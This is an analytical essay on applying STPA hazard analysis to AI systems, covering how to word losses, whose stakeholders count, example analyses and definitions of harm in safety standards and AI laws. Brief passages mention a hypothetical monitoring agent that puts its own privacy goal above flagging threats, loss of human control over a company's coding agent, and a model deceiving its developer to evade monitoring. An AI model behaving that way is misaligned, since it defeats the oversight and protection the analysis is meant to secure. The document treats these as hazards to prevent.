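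Carlucci and colleagues treat loss of control as both a hazard and a loss. They define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This describes a hazard, because the harm has not yet happened. But their list of losses includes loss of human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or code. One hazard they trace to this loss is that the company cannot safely roll back or shut down the AI system. A company in that position has already lost much of its control, so the hazard nearly restates the loss, as it does for the Handbook's drone.

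If analysts treat loss of control as a loss, they look for the states that lead to it, such as an AI system having more permissions than its task needs. They do not have to show that anyone would be harmed, which helps when nobody can foresee what the system would do. But they might then end the analysis at the loss of control, without considering who might be hurt afterwards or how to protect them.

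If loss of control is treated as a hazard, analysts have to write constraints for it. Carlucci and colleagues derive three from each of their hazards: the system must not enter the hazardous state, must detect and leave that state if it does, and must recover if losses have already occurred. But every hazard must also trace back to a listed loss. If the list contains only injuries and financial damage, the analysis would leave out a permanent takeover that caused neither.

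Treating loss of control as a hazard is the better default because it gives designers something to prevent and still makes analysts ask who would be harmed. Stakeholders who value self-government for its own sake can add its loss to the list of losses that this hazard leads to.

### The chat-monitoring example

Barrett and colleagues' glossary defines a loss as harm, damage or cost that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. For hazards, they use the Handbook's definition and its three criteria. Their Appendix B applies these terms to an imagined intelligence agency that has legal access to the chat groups of several terrorism suspects. An AI agent monitors the conversations. When it detects a bomb threat, it flags the conversation to a human intelligence officer. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and can update the AI agent or take it out of operation.

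The appendix gives one loss, "bomb exploding in a crowded area", and one hazard, "unidentified bombing threat". The loss depends on the plotters, who are outside the system boundary. The hazard can occur without leading to a loss, because the plotters might change their minds or the police might hear of the plot from a neighbour. The hazard's wording is slightly loose, since the threat is part of the environment and only the failure to identify it is a state of the system. "The system has not flagged a bomb plot in the chats it monitors" would be clearer.

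In this example, losing control of the AI agent is one of the causes, not the loss or the hazard. In one scenario, the agent prioritises its own goal of privacy over flagging, and so misses threats. The agent is a component of the monitoring system, so its behaviour is a cause for the same reason as the biased model in the housing agency's analysis. Barrett and colleagues also use "loss of control" in a broader sense taken from STAMP, in which control has been lost whenever a system operates outside its safety constraints. In that sense, every hazard involves a loss of control, including an aircraft that slows too little after landing.

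The tables later in the appendix use different wording. The loss becomes "severe injury and loss of life", which is an improvement because it names the harm instead of the explosion. The hazards become unmet constraints, such as one on "appropriately flagging conversations". This is less helpful because an analyst needs to know a hazard before deriving constraints from it.

One row of the tables also adds a loss suffered by people affected by false alarms. The original list needed this entry because, if the only loss is an explosion and the only hazard is a missed threat, a system that flagged every conversation would never enter the hazardous state. Barrett and colleagues include keeping false alarms within limits among the system's goals, but no loss on the original list justifies that goal.

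## Whose values count, and how a value becomes a loss

An outcome is a loss only if stakeholders find it unacceptable, so the list of losses depends on who the stakeholders are and on how someone turns their concerns into entries. Leveson and Thomas give a procedure with three steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators.
2. Ask them what they value and what their goals are.
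3. Turn each value or goal into a loss.

An airline might value a fleet of usable aircraft, which gives "loss of aircraft". A power company's goal is to generate electricity, which gives "loss of power generation". In examples like these, turning the value into a loss takes little more than putting "loss of" in front of it, and everyone can tell whether the loss has happened. Choosing the stakeholders and finding out what they value takes more judgement.

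A system's direct stakeholders are the people who build, run or use it. All four of Leveson and Thomas's example stakeholders are direct. Indirect stakeholders are people who are affected by the system but don't use it, and people who speak for them. Leveson and Thomas leave room for indirect stakeholders with an "etc.", and their sample losses include environmental loss and damage to objects outside the vehicle. But an analyst who considered only the four examples would miss indirect stakeholders, such as a family living next to a factory.

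The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a better prompt in *Normal Accidents* (1984), his book on high-risk technologies. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, he counted risks to operators, passengers, innocent bystanders and future generations. In its notes on the 1999 edition, the internet research group CAIDA also distinguishes active risks from passive ones, which people cannot control and from which someone else usually profits. Bystanders mostly face passive risks, so the people who control those risks have the least reason to think of bystanders when they draw up a list.

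The procedure does not specify who writes the list of losses. Leveson and Thomas also let managers, regulations or customers define the losses, while Leveson in 2026 mentions only the system's stakeholders. Using a regulation can add losses to people who will never attend a meeting, because legislators may have written it to protect them. If managers write the list alone, it will include losses to outsiders only if the managers think of them.

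### A crop-spraying drone

In this hypothetical example, a farm cooperative owns a drone that flies over its members' fields. The drone sprays pesticide wherever an image-recognition model detects signs of crop disease in the camera images. An employee plans the flights and can call the drone back. The fields border a village, a road and a stream.

The cooperative invites a wide range of people to say what they value. Their answers lead to five losses:

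- L-1: death, injury or poisoning
- L-2: damage to the drone, buildings or vehicles
- L-3: harm to water, wildlife or soil
- L-4: diseased crop not treated in time
- L-5: disclosure of images of neighbours or of yield records.

The table shows where each loss came from.

| Stakeholder | Direct or indirect | Value or goal | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who flies the drone | Direct | Health | L-1 |
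| Members of the cooperative | Direct | A saved harvest, working equipment, fertile soil, secrecy about yields | L-2, L-3, L-4, L-5 |
| Field workers | Indirect | Health | L-1 |
| Villagers | Indirect | Health, undamaged homes, privacy | L-1, L-2, L-5 |
| Drivers on the road | Indirect | Health, undamaged vehicles | L-1, L-2 |
| Beekeeper | Indirect | Living bees | L-3 |
| Water authority | Indirect | A clean stream | L-3 |

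If only the direct stakeholders had come, nobody would have mentioned the bees, the stream or photographs of people in their gardens. The employee would still have raised injury, and the members would have raised the drone, the crop, the soil and the yield records, which a grain buyer could use to bargain down their prices. But the entry on injury might have covered only the cooperative's own staff.

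Several entries merge the concerns of different people. The beekeeper and the water authority share L-3, although a pesticide could kill bees without reaching the stream. L-5 combines the villagers' privacy with the members' commercial secrets. Merging keeps the list short, though Leveson and Thomas set no strict minimum or maximum length. The cooperative should still record who asked for each entry, because it may have to split one if the stakeholders later want to rank its concerns differently.

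L-4 comes from a goal, though an analyst could also have taken it from a written mission statement. The members want to save the harvest, and they bought the drone to treat disease in time. They would probably not mind a late treatment if the crop recovered anyway, so "loss of harvest" would be closer to what they value. But frost and hail ruin harvests too, and L-4's narrower wording keeps attention on the drone's job.

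### Four rules for wording losses

Leveson and Thomas also give four tips for avoiding common mistakes in the list. The cooperative's first draft could easily have gone against all four tips.

*A loss can be anything that is unacceptable to any stakeholder.* Suppose the draft said "death or injury of the cooperative's employees". This omits the villagers, who also consider their own deaths unacceptable, so the corrected entry is "death, injury or poisoning", with no restriction on whose. Taken literally, the rule lets a single stakeholder's objection qualify something as a loss. A contractor who used to spray the fields by tractor might find the loss of his business unacceptable. The rule allows the cooperative to list that loss but doesn't require it to, though the cooperative should have a reason for leaving it out that it is willing to write down. When two stakeholders' losses conflict,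 both can be listed, but the stakeholders have to settle the conflict when they rank the losses.

*A loss should not mention individual components or specific causes.* A member worried about the software might write "the image-recognition model misses diseased plants". The corrected entry is "diseased crop not treated in time". With the first wording, the analysts would study the model and might never ask about other causes of the same loss, such as an empty pesticide tank or an employee who cancels a flight because of a wrong weather forecast.

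*A loss may involve parts of the environment that the designer does not control.* The draft might say "pesticide damage to soil in the cooperative's own fields", because the cooperative manages those fields. The corrected version is "harm to water, wildlife or soil". The cooperative can cause this harm even though it does not control where the bees fly or how fast the stream carries a chemical away. Similarly, the nuclear power plant's engineers do not control the city downwind, but their plant can harm it.

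*The list should record special considerations and assumptions, including any losses that the analysis leaves out.* A draft might end with "other nuisance to neighbours, where relevant", but nobody could say whether such a loss had occurred, and the analysts could ignore the drone's noise without telling anyone. A better entry is "Excluded: noise, because flights near the village last less than ten minutes; review this if flights get longer". The villagers may disagree, but they can see the decision and the assumption behind it.

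### Who is at the table

Researchers who apply STPA to AI systems often write the losses themselves, after consulting some of the people involved. *From Silos to Systems* reports three case studies, and its lead author carried out the analysis in each:

- For a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, she held a preliminary meeting with the developer and the data scientist, and relied mainly on a published paper.
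- For a system that sets insulin doses, she met two researchers every month for eight months.
- For image generators that artists use to make storyboards, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, who included artists as well as developers.

The lists differ in ways that fit these sources. The storyboard list starts with losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility. The sepsis list includes the reputation of the physician in charge, but none of its four entries concerns the parents. A parent might have added the distress of a false alarm or painful, unnecessary tests, although "injury" could cover the tests. The three systems also do very different things, so the case studies cannot show how much of the difference comes from who was consulted. For finding losses in AI systems, *From Silos to Systems* recommends published taxonomies of harm, relevant industry regulations,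 and research with the affected communities.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) makes a more deliberate attempt to bring in outsiders. It studies Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and is not a trained model. The city describes it in an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses.

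The study had eight participants. Four worked for the city, three of them in algorithm governance and one as the product owner, who manages Avola's development and maintenance. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between residents and the city. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. De Troya and colleagues class the city's staff as direct stakeholders and the other four as indirect.

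Six of the eight took part in the mapping workshops, two people from the city in one and the four indirect stakeholders in another. After a 20-minute introduction to STPA, they each received a worksheet with 11 questions and a large printed map of the system, drafted from the register and other public documents. They worked alone for 40 minutes, then compared notes and kept annotating for another 40. The researchers merged the six maps into one and coloured each addition by group.

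The city's staff added the political bodies above the tool, from the aldermen who commission it up to the national parliament. The civil society staff added ways to complain that were missing from the register, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments, and whether the assessments still applied to the current version of Avola.

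The ombudsman staff added the least, only support organisations for young people and counsellors whom a citizen could ask for help. One said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other said that their work was about "the human interest" and that thinking in systems was completely different.

The published excerpt of the analysis lists three losses: denial of benefits eligibility, deterioration of system performance, and inability to contest a decision. The first should include the word "wrongful", which de Troya and colleagues use when they introduce the example. The second is doubtful as a loss, since claimants and the city would object mainly to the wrong decisions that deterioration leads to. The third is the most useful, because an analyst who thought only about money would probably miss it. A claimant whom the city has rightly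 refused still loses something if she cannot challenge the refusal.

The participants only mapped the system. De Troya and colleagues carried out the STPA themselves because they considered the full method too complex for the workshops. The paper's abstract still comes close to crediting the participants with these losses, since it says their contributions made it possible to identify the same three items, which it calls hazards. The participants had also seen an example analysis of another welfare system in the introduction. The civil society staff's interest in complaints may well have led to the third loss, but the paper does not trace it to them. The study is good evidence that outsiders add things to a map that insiders leave off, but much weaker evidence about which losses they would list.

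Neither claimants nor the caseworkers who use Avola took part. De Troya and colleagues defend the use of intermediaries by arguing that people can often tell they have suffered an injustice but need legal or technical expertise to prove it and get redress. This is a fair reason to invite an ombudsman, but it doesn't rule out inviting claimants as well. An ombudsman mainly hears from people who complain, and so is unlikely to hear from someone who believes a wrongful refusal was correct, or who is too ill or frightened to write. Claimants also need no expertise to say what they stand to lose, which is all they would have to do at this step of the procedure.

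### When the list contains only the developer's losses

In their analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company, Carlucci and colleagues counted as stakeholders only the developers of frontier AI and their executives. They list six losses:

- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity regarding the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- the company's reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
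- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or code.

Carlucci and colleagues concede that this appears to understate the stakes. They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder and leave out its losses, such as loss of life or of human agency over critical infrastructure, to keep the boundary workable.

The objection to leaving out harm to society is that outsiders may bear the gravest losses. A company can recover from a bad year or a lost lawsuit, but death is permanent. The omission also fits poorly with Carlucci and colleagues' own definition of loss of control, which refers to serious harm to the organisation or to society. Their list of losses includes harm to the organisation but not harm to society, so no hazard in the analysis can be traced to societal harm.

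Adding outsiders' losses would take little work, since the boundary restricts only the hazards. One existing hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. If the developer added a seventh loss, "death or serious injury of people outside the company", the analysts would add its number to the list of losses that this hazard can lead to, without changing the hazard's wording or the boundary. They might also find a few new hazards that endanger only outsiders, which would make the analysis longer but still workable.

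A better defence would be that protecting the company often protects the public too, because the company will lose reputation, revenue and legal standing if the coding agent's work harms the public. But this happens only if somebody discovers the harm, traces it to the company and holds it responsible. Suppose the farm cooperative listed its reputation instead of L-1, and pesticide drifted into a villager's well. The cooperative could protect its reputation by keeping the test results secret, but that wouldn't prevent L-1, because the villager would still be drinking the water.

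Another option is for a regulator to analyse society's losses and treat the developer's hazards as causes. This would be sensible if a regulator did the work and could see enough of the developer's internal systems to do it well. Until then, deaths that the developer leaves off its list of losses may go unanalysed.

The omission matters less in a demonstration of a method than in practice. Carlucci and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and describe their findings as one defensible application, since other analysts might well draw different boundaries and find different hazards. The six losses in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) are also all losses to the AI company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis may include other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security. A developer that used either list to decide whether to deploy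 a model would be considering only its own potential losses.

### Values that resist translation

Putting "loss of" in front of a value works for aircraft and electricity but badly for dignity, because two people could agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether a "loss of dignity" had occurred. The analyst would then struggle to say which system states could lead to that loss.

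*From Silos to Systems* draws on value-sensitive design to handle such values. In this approach, designers identify the values of the people a technology affects and consider them throughout its design. The paper defines a loss as a stakeholder's value being disregarded or violated, so a loss can occur without any damage. It sorts losses into three categories. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death or property damage. Performance-related losses include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover harm to individuals and groups outside the other two categories, and most of the values that are hard to translate fall into this category.

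For the insulin system, the sociotechnical loss is "loss of quality of life", which the paper explains as comfort and autonomy. This is clearer than "loss of autonomy" alone, but the two values can conflict. A pump that adjusts every dose by itself is comfortable because the patient no longer has to think about dosing, but this also leaves the patient with fewer decisions. An analyst needs to know which value patients care about more, or whether they see a conflict at all. For the storyboard system, "loss of diversity" could refer to the range of visual styles, the people shown in the images or the artists who get work, and each reading would lead to different hazards.

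Such entries are hard to write partly because people disagree about the values. *From Silos to Systems* points out that engineers have traditionally applied STPA to technologies whose dangers everyone recognises, such as aircraft, which can crash. But people dispute which harms from AI are unacceptable, and the answer often depends on the context. Better wording can show stakeholders what they disagree about, though it cannot remove the disagreement.

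Analysts can get better wording by asking for cases. If a welfare claimant says that the city must respect her dignity, the analyst can ask what would violate it. She might mention being refused without a reason, or having to prove for the third time that her husband is dead. Other people can recognise these outcomes, so the analyst can write them as losses, such as "claimant refused without an understandable reason". De Troya and colleagues' "inability to contest decision" is another example, and it captures part of what people mean when they ask for respect.

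Translating a value into a loss nearly always leaves something out. A claimant may be able to contest a decision and still find the process humiliating. The ombudsman staff made a similar point about the system maps, and de Troya and colleagues accept it, writing that such maps cannot convey the human story and so are unlikely to address the concerns of the citizens affected. A list of losses has the same weakness, since it contains even less detail than a map.

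The drone's L-5 is also incomplete. It covers the disclosure of images of neighbours but not the filming itself, and a villager may object to being filmed in her garden even if the cooperative deletes every image the same evening. The cooperative could widen the entry to "images of neighbours taken or disclosed without their consent", which would probably mean changing where the drone flies. Or it could keep L-5 as it is and record that it has excluded the filming itself. It should not assume that "disclosure" covers everything the villagers meant by privacy. Writing the original value next to each loss lets a later reader compare the two and see what is missing.

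Some of what people mean by dignity concerns how others treat them, including whether they are asked about decisions that affect them. A list of outcomes can never fully express that. Even if the cooperative wrote an excellent entry on privacy, villagers it hadn't spoken to could still complain that it had decided for them what they had to lose.

### Stakeholders who cannot speak

Some of the people in Perrow's four groups cannot attend a meeting to speak for themselves. CAIDA gives two examples of his future victims, the fetus and the future user. For the drone, those who cannot speak for themselves include a field worker's unborn child, whoever farms the land in 40 years, and the bees.

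Future people seldom need an entry of their own. L-1 covers "death, injury or poisoning" with no limit on when it happens or to whom, so it includes a child harmed before birth. L-3 covers soil that pesticide ruins for the next generation of farmers. Analysts are more likely to overlook future people when they assume a time limit without stating it. The cooperative's analysts might think only of workers who fall ill within a day or two of spraying, because a local doctor would connect those cases with the drone. They could add a note to L-1 that it includes illness that appears years after exposure. If they want a time limit, the rule about recording exclusions applies to it too.

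Someone still has to be chosen to raise these losses. A public health doctor could speak for unborn children, and the water authority already speaks for people who will drink from the stream in future. The ombudsman in the Dutch study has a similar role, but a claimant who thinks the ombudsman has misunderstood her can object. An unborn child cannot correct the doctor, so the doctor's claims need some other check, such as evidence on what the pesticide does in pregnancy.

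Representatives also bring interests of their own. The beekeeper speaks up for honeybees because they are his livelihood. He might be content if the cooperative warned him before each flight so that he could close the hives, but this would not protect wild bees, which have no hives to close. "Wildlife" in L-3 includes wild bees, but nobody at the meeting has a reason to insist on protecting them unless the cooperative also invites a conservation group.

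## Harm to people, property and the environment

Stakeholders can usually start their list of losses from existing texts. Leveson and Thomas allow losses to be taken from regulations, and several safety standards and AI laws already name outcomes that developers must prevent or report. These standards and laws all include death and serious injury but differ on property, the environment, distress and violations of rights, so a developer who copies the list from one text may omit losses that another covers.

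### Harm in four product-safety standards

Most product-safety standards use the word "harm" for what STPA calls a loss. They take the term from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives the committees that write international standards a shared vocabulary for safety. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical" from the 1999 edition's "physical injury". Other standards adopted the definition at different dates, and ISO 26262 covers only harm to people.

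| Standard | Subject | People | Property | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Safety in standards generally | Injury or damage to health | Yes | Yes |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety systems generally | Physical injury or damage to health | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Electronic systems in road vehicles | Physical injury or damage to health | No | No |
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Medical devices | Injury or damage to health | Yes | Yes |

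The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 was narrower. It counted damage to property or the environment only if people's health suffered as a result.

Suppose a software fault freezes the camera image in a driverless delivery van. The neural network keeps reporting an empty road, and the van hits a roadside fuel tank. Nobody is nearby, but the fuel runs into a stream and kills the fish. IEC 61508 defines harm to include this damage to property and the environment, while the definition in ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, covers only harm to people. An ISO 26262 analysis would still treat the frozen image as dangerous, since the van could have hit a person. But ISO 26262 requires no safety measures against faults that can only damage property, such as one that makes a parking assistant scrape an empty car at walking pace.

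Whether a standard's definition of harm covers distress can depend on the word "physical". If an app that examines photographs of moles wrongly tells a user that she has skin cancer, she may suffer panic attacks until a doctor corrects the mistake. ISO 14971 covers the panic attacks as damage to health. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are less clear, because "physical" could describe the injury alone or the damage to health as well. None of the four standards covers a loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects, unless the rejection makes her ill.

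### Outcomes named in AI law

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
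- serious harm to property or the environment.

The entry on rights is the only one with no threshold of seriousness. Read literally, it covers a hiring model that illegally rejects one applicant because of her sex.

Because of the words "directly or indirectly", the Act also covers AI systems that only give advice. Suppose a hospital's model wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, a doctor sends him home on that basis, and he dies. The model has indirectly led to his death, even though the doctor made the decision. The Act doesn't limit how long such a chain of causes can be.

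The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess claims for public benefits, will have to report them too. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

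California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers much rarer events. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. In a single incident, the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

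- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or bodily injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone tampering with it or stealing it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't have to harm anyone to be reportable, so in STPA's terms it is a hazard or a cause, not a loss.

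New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with California's terms and thresholds, so the two states' laws now cover nearly the same outcomes. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report.

Suppose a grid operator follows a frontier model's bad advice, and 60 people die in the resulting blackout. This fits the European definition of a serious incident, but it probably isn't a catastrophe under either state's law, because the model did none of the things on California's list. The state laws define a catastrophe by particular causes as well as an outcome, and Leveson and Thomas advise against including causes in a list of losses. Including them may be sensible in a law with a narrow purpose, but a developer who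 used these definitions as a list of losses would miss the blackout and every accident that kills 50 people or fewer.

### Psychological, social and rights harms

Some non-physical harms can fit under an existing entry in a list of losses. Distress that makes someone ill is damage to health, and discrimination may breach a law that the list already mentions. For other cases, analysts can work through a published taxonomy. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses one with five categories. Allocative harm includes the denial of a loan, and representational harm includes the reinforcement of stereotypes. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. The remaining categories are interpersonal harm, such as non-consensual sexual images, and harm to social systems.

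*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) used the same taxonomy in an early attempt to apply STPA to such harms. Its main case was a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. Most US states have software that calculates such scores, which physicians and pharmacists see before prescribing or dispensing opioids and similar drugs. The team consisted of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to a real system, so they based an imagined one on user manuals, pharmacy procedures, state laws and published research.

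They began with about 30 losses, and merged them into five:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- disparity of benefit or harm between groups
- social or economic injury, such as damage to reputation, work, family or privacy
- damage to the quality of healthcare, such as doctors abandoning their patients
- coerced criminality or unsafe treatment.

The most distinctive entry is coerced criminality. A patient in pain whose doctor refuses treatment may buy drugs illegally, risking both arrest and an overdose. A list copied from ISO 14971 would include the overdose but not the arrest.

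The team identified 11 hazards, then 13 unsafe control actions in two of the system's seven main control loops. The most important finding was that the states wanted to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but developers optimised the score to reduce diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. As the states adopted these programmes, diversion fell while overdose deaths rose. Much else changed in the same years, so this doesn't show that the programmes caused any deaths, but it does show that the score could achieve what it was optimised for while the loss it was meant to prevent became more common.

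Other researchers had already found this mismatch. Jatho and colleagues argue that they found it in the first steps of STPA, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had read research on these scores before they started. They also found a danger in how the programmes rate physicians. Patients affect their physician's rating, so a cautious physician may refuse those who most need treatment.

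The other case was facial recognition in police investigations, with four losses for society and five for individuals. Society could lose justice, public resources, opportunity for a group, and privacy. The individual losses ranged from death to missing out on a job after a wrongful arrest. Privacy appeared on both lists because a person can object both to the police watching her and to living in a surveillance state. In one scenario, the software matches a photograph to an innocent person who looks like the suspect, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and the police obtain a warrant.

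This analysis produced 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, but several of the hazards, including "operator error" and mislabelled photographs, are causes, which would come in step four of the Handbook's method. Jatho and colleagues also call the losses "stakeholder-defined", although neither team included a patient, a pharmacist, a police officer or anyone who had faced wrongful arrest. The case studies show that STPA can accommodate social losses, but they are weaker evidence that the lists contain the right losses.

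*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the storyboard case that later appeared in *From Silos to Systems*. It analyses a text-to-image model at three stages: when engineers prepare its training data, when they combine it with filters in a product, and when a filmmaker uses it. At each stage, it applies both STPA and FMEA, the older method that starts from failures. All three STPAs use the same six losses: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

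The two methods found 47 failure modes and 47 unsafe control actions across the three stages. Both found that the filter that removes non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The product might then fail to recognise the words that artists from those groups use. STPA also found problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical guidelines might give the product team their filtering requirements too late.

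The six losses came from what artists and developers valued, so they leave out harm to the people depicted in generated images. One hazard in the analysis is that the training data contain harmful content, which could lead the model to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Rismani and colleagues trace this hazard to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation, but the reputation is that of the artist, the developers or the company. The person depicted is humiliated and may suffer more than any of them. Adding a loss such as "a person appears in a sexual image without consenting to it" would cover this harm.

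The researchers call their work a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They compared their findings with existing literature and found that some were already known and others were apparently new. This comparison could not show how many hazards they had missed.

Later work has not always improved the wording of losses. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) uses STPA to build an assurance case for ethical requirements. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its requirements. The paper gives eight example losses for transparency. Four concern missing documents, such as "loss of documentation regarding the data used for testing and validation", and two concern technical checks on the quality of explanations.

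Missing documents are better treated as causes of losses than as losses themselves, because few people would object to them if they had no consequences. People object when a claimant cannot find out why an agency refused her, or when investigators cannot trace the error that led to the refusal. Similarly, de Troya and colleagues treat an algorithm's opacity as a hazard. Defining the loss as missing documentation also affects the next step of Zhou and Chen's analysis, because the hazard they link to it is that nobody has obtained the documentation.

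Zhou and Chen's case study is a system that shortlists job applicants. They name seven groups of stakeholders, including suppliers, regulators and the "AI users" who rely on the system's output to make decisions. Job applicants are not one of the seven and would have to count as members of the general public, whom Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of stakeholders' goals. An applicant could have suggested a loss that is easier to recognise, such as "qualified applicant rejected because of her sex".

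### The objection that these harms are too vague

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The participants did not share a definition of these risks. Some meant harm to users or society, others a breach of their company's published AI principles, and a few a violation of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists think about harms while engineers think about failures.

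Several participants doubted that anyone could turn social harms into something an engineer can work with. A research scientist called it one of the biggest open problems to "operationalize these complex social constructs" so that evaluation could scale. An ethicist warned that analysts using STPA would pick proxies for social phenomena, and that "they're going to be insufficient". These were first impressions, since the interviewer spent only about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it. But the participants knew the problem from their own work, and their objection has two parts:

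1. An engineer can only design against an outcome if people can tell whether it has happened.
2. People disagree about what counts as unfair, undignified or harmful to society, so they often cannot tell whether such a harm has happened.

If both parts are true, engineers cannot design against these harms.

The usual reply to the second part is that stakeholders can word the loss as an outcome that others recognise, as with the claimant's idea of dignity, and that engineers can design against that outcome. Rismani and colleagues connect this to measurement by defining an attribute as an observable property of the system and a criterion as the threshold it must meet. If the attribute crosses the threshold, the system may be in a hazardous state, which could lead to harm.

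Wrongful denial of a service can be defined as a loss in terms that can be checked. A benefits agency could word the loss as "an eligible claimant does not receive the benefit within 30 days of applying". The law determines who is eligible, and payment records show who received the money. The agency still has to look for wrongful refusals, because many claimants never appeal. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims in a year and 20 claimants win their appeals. If it re-examines 100 of those refusals chosen at random and finds 15 of them wrong, the total number of wrongful refusals is probably nearer 150.

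This wording depends on a rule for who should have received the service. Welfare law usually provides one, but no rule determines which of 200 job applicants deserved an interview. An employer could define a narrower loss, such as "applicant rejected for a reason unrelated to the job". This would be easier to recognise than "unfair rejection", though people would still disagree about whether some reasons, such as a gap in employment, are related to the job.

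Unequal error rates are a harder case. They are easy to observe, but a system has several error rates, and equalising one can leave another unequal. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, with 800 eligible claimants in group A and 500 in group B. In both groups, it wrongly refuses 10 per cent of eligible claimants and wrongly approves 10 per cent of ineligible ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
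|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants | 800 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused | 80 | 50 |
| Rightly refused | 180 | 450 |
| Share of eligible claimants refused | 10% | 10% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 31% | 10% |

Eligible claimants in both groups face the same 10 per cent risk of refusal, but a refusal in group A is about three times as likely to be wrong. A member of group A could reasonably call this unfair, and the agency could just as reasonably reply that the risk is equal. Better measurement will not settle the dispute, because both sides accept the numbers. The stakeholders have to decide which inequality they find unacceptable and record it as a loss.

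People defining losses for an AI system also need to decide how much inequality is too much. Jatho and colleagues point out that a facial recognition system can be more than 99 per cent accurate for every demographic group and still cause harmful disparities. If it is 99.9 per cent accurate for one group and 99.1 per cent for another, its error rate is nine times as high for the second group. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, a search covering New York City's 5.4 million adults would misidentify about 5,400 people.

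If "unequal error rates" is the only loss on the list, the agency could eliminate it by wrongly refusing more people in the group that it had treated better. The list therefore also needs "eligible claimant does not receive the benefit" as a separate loss. Unequal error rates are a loss too if stakeholders would object to them even when nobody lost money; otherwise they are a hazard.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that organisations can make such judgements. Its method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, an older technique for finding dangers before a design is complete. Analysts map a process and look for unfairness at each step, whether it comes from software, people or rules. They separate unfair treatment from intentional, justified differences, such as preferring an applicant with the right qualification.

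Broccia and colleagues applied the method to recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Up to 27 per cent of the elements in these processes had a fairness hazard. Staff at both organisations confirmed that the hazards were relevant and approved most of the proposed remedies, such as independent review and collective decisions, but warned that local conditions might make some hard to introduce. This is evidence that people who know a process can recognise unfairness in it, though the researchers did not test whether recruitment became fairer.

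The objection therefore doesn't justify leaving out social harms, but some of them lack good measures. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. About 90 per cent concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and very few concerned dignity. Most assessed the model or its output instead of the whole system, and few came with guidance on thresholds or a clear link to the harm that people experience. An engineer who wants to prevent humiliation will find few suitable measures, and may substitute something easier to count, such as the number of offensive words in an output. The loss should keep its original wording even without a good measure, because analysts using STPA can still search for states that lead to it and don't have to estimate a probability.

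Some people object to a system itself rather than to any particular outcome. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. STPA or FMEA could make it slightly safer, but neither would address the objection that this task should not be automated at all. Someone has to decide whether to build the system before asking how to make it safe.

### Accidental and planned environmental harm

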